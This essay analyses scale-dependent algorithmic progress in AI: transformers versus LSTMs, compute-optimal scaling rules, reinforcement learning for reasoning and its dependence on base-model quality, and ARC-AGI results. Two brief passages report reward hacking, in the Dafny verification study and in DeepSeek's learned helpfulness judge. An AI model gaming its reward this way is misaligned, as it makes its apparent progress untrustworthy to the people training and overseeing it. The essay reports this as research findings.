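Gundlach and colleagues trained families of models on the same collection of web text. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. One group of transformers used modern components, and another approximated the 2017 recipe. To keep the comparison fair, they tried eight step sizes at a range of model sizes for each family and used the results to set the step size for the full runs. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 graphics cards.

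They measured performance by *loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Some uncertainty about the next token is unavoidable, and they estimated its contribution at 1.9. The rest of the loss fell as a power of compute:

- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- 2017-style transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
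- Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformers' larger exponents mean that their loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the lines to the compute used for notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The two transformer lines are nearly parallel, so the improvements made after 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale within this range.

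The formulas show how the value of one method changes. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to that of the 2017-style transformer gives

f(C) ≈ C^0.247 / 1,250

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.8:

| LSTM compute, C | Loss | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain, f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 5.3 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 4.0 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 40 |
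| 10²² FLOP | 3.2 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 220 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7 | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 1,200 |

In the top row of the table, one of AlexNet's graphics cards would train the LSTM in under six hours and the transformer in about 47 minutes, so a researcher with a working LSTM might not bother to switch. In the bottom row, the same transformer method uses slightly less compute than the 2023 trend for notable models, and an LSTM would need more than a thousand times as much to match it.

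These results show no sign of an enabling threshold, because the transformer was already well ahead in the smallest runs compared. The pattern in speech recognition may be closer to a threshold. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but that LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

A second innovation, a better way to divide compute between model size and training text, gained value with scale for a different reason. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts how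 their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the older Gopher, which had 280 billion, after training with the same compute on four times as much text.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older rule wasted. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little text. Applying both rules to three budgets gives:

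| Compute | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

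At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give nearly the same result, so switching would have achieved little. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a very large model trained on far too little text. The shortage of text adds 0.31 to the loss, ten times as much as the model's limited size adds.

The transformer outperformed the LSTM at every scale in the experiments, and by a wider margin at larger scales. The new rule corrected an error that was harmless in the small models Kaplan and colleagues had studied and became expensive only when others extrapolated from them to larger ones. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, a failure to count some of the parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Careful small experiments could have revealed at least the last two, although nobody had much reason to look until companies were training large models.

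### Eighty-eight per cent of the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023. Replacing LSTMs with transformers that followed Kaplan's rule gave a 352-fold gain, and switching to Chinchilla's rule gave a further 3.7-fold gain. All other changes together gave a 2.6-fold gain, mostly from *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold.

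They compared the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. Earlier summaries of their work, including one by MIT FutureTech, give 91%, but that figure comes from an older version of the work and is based on the larger training runs of 2025.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, all the methods together may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold. Under Moore's law, hardware would have improved about 32-fold over ten years. Someone training small models on a fixed budget would have gained more from cheaper chips than from a decade of research on methods.

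A steady trend in efficiency could come from one old idea and growing compute rather than a stream of new ideas. Suppose a company invents nothing after the modern transformer and simply trains larger models, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year. Its methods would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with the previous year's transformers. In that case, extrapolating the trend would be safe only while compute kept growing.

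### How far to trust the extrapolation

The weakest part of the argument is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. The largest LSTM trained, with 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, took about 10¹⁷ FLOP. On the fitted line, reaching a loss of 4.4 takes nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP, so even the 29-fold figure probably relies on some extrapolation. An LSTM that matched a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred million times as much as that largest LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a similar criticism of an earlier version of the study and points out that the effect of scale might itself change with scale.

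Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the whole line shift, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In both tests, most of the reconstructed progress came from the two scale-dependent changes, so the estimate of their share is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

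Gundlach and colleagues also used only one LSTM design, with a single layer, because two layers did worse at every size they tried. They had good reason to drop an older setting that worsened the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, while years of work have gone into scaling transformers, so a better way to scale LSTMs might narrow the gap. Following usual practice, they also let the LSTM learn from errors over only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 in each sequence.

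A plain LSTM is also weaker than the models researchers were using in 2017, when the best translation systems already combined recurrence with attention. The gain from the LSTM to the transformer therefore overstates what the transformer added, because some of that gain comes from attention, which was introduced three years earlier.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Counting FLOP ignores that the transformer can do its calculations in parallel, which was the main reason for designing it. An LSTM that needed the same number of operations would still take longer to train on the same graphics cards. Gundlach and colleagues also assumed that mixture-of-experts models give the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain rises with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and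 the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the scale-dependent share is larger than 88%.

Better training data is a rival explanation for part of the trend. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of designs and text collections dating from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better text improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold, judged by scores on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the text, so differences in text may explain some of the remaining gap between their total of 3,360 and the 22,000 they set out to explain. But Patel and Han's comparison begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it cannot measure the gain from replacing LSTMs. They also argue that later designs were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking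 down, a benefit that would hardly appear at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### A second study of scale-dependent methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already suggested that the most valuable methods depend on scale. They estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of 20 to 50, using the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues reported. Both figures compare the transformer with combinations of ConvS2S networks, which took eight times as much compute to train as a single one. The smaller transformer used about a third of the compute of a single ConvS2S network and scored two points higher on translation into German. The range is therefore a poor estimate of the gain over LSTMs, and it can't show whether the gain grows with scale.

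Sanderson and colleagues also tested several methods in small language models of two sizes. They expected the first three rows of the table to help at any scale and the last two to help only at large scale:

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary coding of positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus faster attention software | 3.48 | 1.80 |
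| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (shares keys and values to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The last two methods wasted compute in the smaller model and roughly broke even in the larger one. That change is in the expected direction, but neither method clearly became an advantage. The gains that were supposed to be independent of compute shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. Its reported loss in the larger model, 3.418, is lower than the ordinary model's 3.542, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

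Henry Josephson, one of the team, wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A reader replied online that the experiments then included only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention. The current version of the study adds sparse attention, but two methods are still very few. Multi-query attention is also meant to make a finished model run more efficiently, which the experiments did not measure.

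The same reader's more important objection was that the original experiments on the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention each used only about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The training compute that Vaswani and colleagues reported supports this figure for the transformer. Josephson's evidence shows at most that these methods help more in large runs, not that researchers needed large runs to find them.

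### Invention and payoff

Compute explains the growth of the transformer's benefits better than it explains the date of its invention. Missing ideas account for most of the five-year lag before the transformer was invented. Its benefits then grew with every increase in training compute, with no further delay detectable in the fitted lines. Forethought argues that this growth also makes such methods harder to miss. If nobody had found the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would stand out, because it might still be a hundred times more efficient than an LSTM.

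The size of the transformer's gain was easier to predict than its invention. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used graphics cards that first went on sale in 2017, so someone could have run the same experiments soon after the transformer appeared. The results would have shown its lead widening with scale, and a forecaster could have combined them with the trend in training compute. A forecast for 2023 would have been very uncertain, because the total gain could plausibly have been anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of times. But it would have shown that the transformer was much more valuable than its modest improvement in translation suggested.

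Such a forecast assumes that somebody will pay for the larger runs. It also assumes that budgets don't affect which methods researchers choose, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that growing compute may have steered them towards methods that work best at large scale. The transformer does show that inventing a method can take far less computing power than exploiting it. Vaswani and colleagues needed one machine with eight graphics cards to gain two points on a translation test. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that gains of more than a thousandfold came only with training runs hundreds of times larger.

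## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the quality of the base model

The transformer outperformed the LSTM even in small experiments, but early attempts at reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a language model for solving problems correctly, improved models a little and then stalled. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched it. The training method was mostly old, but the *base model*, a language model after pretraining on text and before further training for particular behaviour, had improved a great deal.

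### How the training works

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so the best account is DeepSeek's description of its model R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. The simplest version, R1-Zero, started from a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. Training repeated four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Each answer contains some reasoning and a final result.
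2. **Check.** A program compares the result with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A separate reward covers the layout of the answer.
3. **Compare.** The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. **Update.** The training procedure makes the text of above-average answers more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely.

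If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, but reasoning that tends to come before correct answers becomes more common.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these rounds, producing about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The finished R1 needed more training stages because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek added rewards based on human preferences only in the last stage, once the model reasoned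 well.

Ronald Williams published the basic update method, the policy gradient, in 1992, and AlphaGo's self-play training used the same idea. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues applied a simple form of it to language models in STaR. They had a model write out its reasoning, much as in the chain-of-thought prompting of the same year, and then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. DeepSeek's comparison step dates from 2024, but it was not essential, since Guo and colleagues found that PPO, a 2017 algorithm, did nearly as well on mathematics problems after careful tuning.

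### Why a weak base model learns little

The comparison step is useless when all 16 answers are wrong, because every score is 0 and no answer is better than the average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward part of the update is then exactly zero.

How often this happens depends on the model's *pass rate* p, the share of its attempts at a problem that are correct. The chance that G independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^G, so the chance of at least one success is

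1 − (1 − p)^G

A group with 16 correct answers is equally useless, since again no answer stands out. The table gives the results for G = 16:

| Pass rate | Chance of at least one correct answer | Useful questions in a round of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 5% | 56% | 18 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 32 |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 18 |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, the model writes 512 answers in each round and learns from one question every other round. At 5%, it learns from 35 times as many questions. Reinforcement learning therefore becomes practical gradually as the base model improves. When pass rates are low, a model with a tenth of the rate needs about ten times as many attempts to produce the same number of successes. Compute can make up for a weak base model, but a training run that costs $200,000 at a pass rate of 5% would cost about $7 million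 at 0.1%.

Modest improvements in a base model can carry it across this range. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, its pass rate is 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. At 86% per step, the pass rate is 4.9%, and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 1.3% to 55%. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is probably weaker, but the calculation suggests how steady progress in pretraining could produce a sudden jump.

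AlphaGo Zero could learn even though it started with random moves, because it played against itself. One side won every game, so about half the moves came from a winner, however badly it played. A model learning to solve mathematics problems has no equally weak opponent to beat, so if it starts out too weak, it may never produce a correct answer to learn from.

### Ways to soften the threshold

One remedy is to start with easier problems. Cai and colleagues let each model try every training problem up to 256 times, sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared, and chose a mixture that was hard but still produced some successes. In each of three rounds, they also trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts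 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's solutions, so the result does not isolate the effect of easier problems.

Partial credit is another remedy. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software can prove that a program meets its specification. The reward came in stages, for code that built and for code that passed verification. The model's average reward was only 0.022 at the start, but it rose during training. However, a model can collect partial credit without solving the problem. Rewards on new problems eventually fell behind those on training problems, which kept rising, and the researchers had to check for programs that exploited the scoring.

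More attempts per question also help when successes are rare, but they require the extra computation shown in the table. They may not help if wrong reasoning often leads to a correct answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which training can reinforce such faulty reasoning and get stuck. Training avoids this if the base model is likely enough to choose the right step at the start, a requirement that would remain even with unlimited computing power for more attempts.

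### DeepSeek's smaller models

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither made meaningful progress on the AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and Guo and colleagues recommend using large models to test the method.

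Their other results make it doubtful that size was the whole problem. They also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. On the 2025 AIME, which could not have been in its training data, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So a 7-billion-parameter model could benefit from this training if it was already good enough at mathematics.

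DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving a base model with 32 billion parameters. One was reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 rounds. The other was distillation, in which the smaller model learned to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
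| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Small models can evidently do much of this reasoning once they have examples to copy. They have more trouble discovering it by trial and error, as the pass-rate argument predicts.

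The reinforcement learning cost little compared with the base model. Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800 graphics cards, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took another 41,000, and preparing its examples took 5,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the total was $294,000. This excludes the base model, which would have cost over $5 million at the same price, and the experiments on smaller models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

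### Two models of the same size

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, trained by the same method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

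Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to how Qwen behaved before reinforcement learning. It was already more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. They then trained Llama briefly on examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning, and it matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well. When the examples instead contained meaningless text of the same length, Llama still scored only about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

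They also added 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits to Llama's pretraining, and Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. It improved little when given a similar amount of mathematical text that lacked the habits. By the usual estimate for language models, one pass through the habit-rich text took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of what training AlexNet took. Increasing the model's size added the habits much less effectively. Llama-3.1-70B, with more than twenty times as many parameters, still rarely backtracked.

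This is the best evidence that compute was not the only thing missing, because a tiny amount of well-chosen text made the difference. But producing that text relied on stronger models that had taken a lot of compute to train. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters selected and rewrote the documents, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short course. The experiments also covered only one puzzle and two families of models.

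### Does the training add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, the base model sets the limit as well as the starting point. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with versions that had been through reinforcement learning. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing many attempts at each problem, and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

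The trained models won when they had one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
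| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at one problem while removing a rare approach that sometimes solved another. Yue and colleagues found that, with enough attempts, the base models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained models could solve. Distilled models solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested.

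Guessing is a serious weakness of this test. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. A base model whose wrong answers are more varied also benefits more from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six they could judge, at least one answer had sound reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing a set of tests by luck is nearly impossible, so guessing can't explain the whole pattern.

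Later work found that reinforcement learning can also increase the number of problems a model can solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and other tasks. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model seldom solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On most of the mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. Khatri and colleagues also mention ProRL, which used 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

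Cheng and colleagues looked directly for new strategies. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Many of these approaches may have been rare rather than new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Making a rare approach more common can still widen coverage considerably. If training raises a pass rate from 0.05% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 40% to 99%.

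The dispute is partly about what counts as new. An ability that shows up once in ten thousand attempts is useless to anyone who can't check ten thousand answers, so making it reliable is a real gain. But in nearly all these experiments, training relied on successes that the base model could already produce, however rarely, and that matters more for explaining when the jump happened.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

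Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how results depend on the amount of reinforcement learning. They described the pass rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In their best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, the model has made 10% of its gain when compute reaches a third of M and 90% when it reaches three times M, so 80% of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. A company that increases compute by that much between models could go from near the bottom of such a curve to near the top in one release.

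The curve predicted well once training was under way. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. Their most stable fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so the method can't predict before training whether a model will start to improve. The scores it predicts are for problems similar to the training set. Cheng and colleagues found that such forecasts were less reliable for some subjects and training mixtures than for others.

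Using a better base model improved results more than extra reinforcement learning did. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. Small technical choices also affected the ceiling. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Numerical errors, as well as weak base models, may therefore have contributed to the levelling off seen in some earlier attempts.

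Longer answers use more compute too. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 rounds of training, accuracy and answer length both jumped. Khatri and colleagues found that the benefit came more slowly. Longer answers delayed progress at first but raised the performance that training could eventually reach.

### Why 2024 and not 2022?

Raw compute doesn't explain well why reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived when it did. DeepSeek-V3-Base used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If chip utilization was the same as in pretraining, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Compute on roughly the base model's scale was also available by 2022. Google's PaLM, announced in April of that year, had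 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 was a far better model than PaLM, though training it took a similar amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods reduced it 16-fold between the two models. The compute explanation therefore works better with effective compute, which counts improvements in methods, than with physical compute. PaLM could also handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, a small fraction of the length of R1-Zero's longest answers.

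Pretraining data probably explains part of the difference. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. Hardly any such pages existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Qwen2-Math-7B benefited from reinforcement learning even though it came out a month before o1 and so could not have been trained on o1's output. It may still have been trained on text written by earlier models.

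Reliable checkers were available in time. GSM8K and MATH, two large sets of mathematics problems with known answers, both date from 2021, and running code against tests is much older. But many researchers were using a second model to judge answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains why a program is better when it can check the answers. A program needs almost no computing power and gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas a model being trained can exploit a learned judge's mistakes. DeepSeek saw this happen with a learned judge of helpfulness, which gave the model rising scores while the model got worse at programming contests. Programs are little help in judging essays or general advice, and DeepSeek left out even mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to check.

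Laboratories' priorities are harder to assess, because companies seldom publish the projects they turned down. Gandhi and colleagues write that older methods of this kind stopped improving after a few rounds, which gave researchers a reason to try something else. DeepSeek spent time on models that graded each step of the reasoning, then abandoned them. Once R1 had shown that a simple recipe worked, others quickly copied it. TinyZero, the small replication whose code Gandhi and colleagues used, was online by 24 January 2025, within about a week of R1's release. Suitable base models already existed by then, so for at least a few months the missing input was the knowledge that the recipe worked.

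Good base models were therefore scarcer than raw compute. Much of their quality still came from compute, since pretraining used over 25 times as much as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The most direct test would be to apply DeepSeek's recipe to PaLM. A sharp improvement would mean that laboratories had overlooked the method for two years. Otherwise, they had been waiting for better base models.

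A forecaster in 2022 could have predicted part of this by tracking how often new base models solved checkable problems and estimating when a group of 16 answers would usually contain a correct one. The forecast would have been rough. Qwen and Llama had similar scores on Countdown before reinforcement learning but very different ones afterwards, so the forecaster would also have needed to look at how the models reasoned or run a short trial.

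## ARC-AGI: scores that stayed near zero and then rose quickly

ARC-AGI, a series of three visual puzzle tests, provides an unusually good record of how fast reasoning models improved and what it cost to run them. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first test in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop, now runs all three tests and an annual contest. General-purpose language models scored 5% or less on each test at first, then improved rapidly. ARC Prize publishes the cost of many test runs, but the leading AI companies mostly keep their training compute secret.

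### One puzzle in three versions

In each ARC-AGI-1 task, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several blue outlines. In the second grid, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and those with a gap stay empty. The solver has two attempts to produce the right result for a new set of outlines. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a task typically has three example pairs, and grids are at most 30 × 30 cells.

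ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. For example, the colour that fills an outline might depend on how many corners the outline has, and a key at the edge of the grid shows the colour for each number. People took about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first test and 300 seconds for one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

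ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, turns the puzzles into simple games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player might discover that clicking on an outline fills it and that the level ends when all the closed outlines are full.

Chollet wanted tests that models could not solve just by training on more text. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles doesn't supply the answer. Three examples are also too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles require no language or facts, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC Prize keeps private the puzzles it uses for official scores.

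### Five years on ARC-AGI-1

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The growth rate Gundlach and colleagues cite implies that the training compute of notable models grew nearly 300-fold over those four years.

Specialised programs did much better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. During 2024 the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). One important technique was *test-time training*, in which a program adjusts its network's weights using the examples in a new puzzle before answering.

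That report described the test as "unbeaten" on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, ARC Prize announced results for o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) covers two runs on 100 private puzzles:

| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

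The larger run used about 170 times as much compute and gained 12 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. Extra attempts therefore explain little of the rise from 5%. Each attempt also used about 56,000 tokens, but long attempts help only if a model can make progress by reasoning at length.

Chollet concluded that "further progress is about new ideas" and that more compute could not have brought GPT-4 to o3's level. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible lines of reasoning, though OpenAI had not explained how it worked. *ARC-AGI-3* supports part of his argument, reporting that base models still performed poorly on the first ARC-AGI test in March 2026, after another year of growth in training.

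But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to show how much it helped. A combination of many low-cost contest entries also scored high, reaching 81% on a separate private set, which was above the score of o3's cheaper run.

Part of the test can be solved with very little compute. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. Even if computing had been 100 times more expensive in 2020, the run would have cost $67. The 2020 winner's score of 20% therefore reflects a missing method more than a shortage of computing power. The comparison is a little unfair, since Vakde's 44% is on public puzzles that researchers had been studying for years.

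### ARC-AGI-2 on a fixed budget

The harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 brought o3 down to 3% in May 2025, in the paper that introduced the test. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | not given |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | $31 |
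| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61% | $0.04 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | not given |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91% | up to $0.42 |

The software added to Gemini, from the company Poetiq, repeatedly used feedback to improve the model's answers. It raised the score by 23 points and the cost by a factor of 38, so spending more on each puzzle helped.

The contest comes closest to holding that spending fixed. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score still rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Better base models are one reason. The 2025 winner used a model with 4 billion parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters and scored 87% on the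 public leaderboard. To fit the model on four graphics cards, Frieder removed parts of it and stored many of its numbers in three bits each. Contestants could thus use models from much larger training runs that someone else had paid for.

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to a high score, but that reaching the same score cheaply required new ideas. Within a year, contestants had reached a high score and matched it cheaply. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training, which sounds more like engineering than a single new idea.

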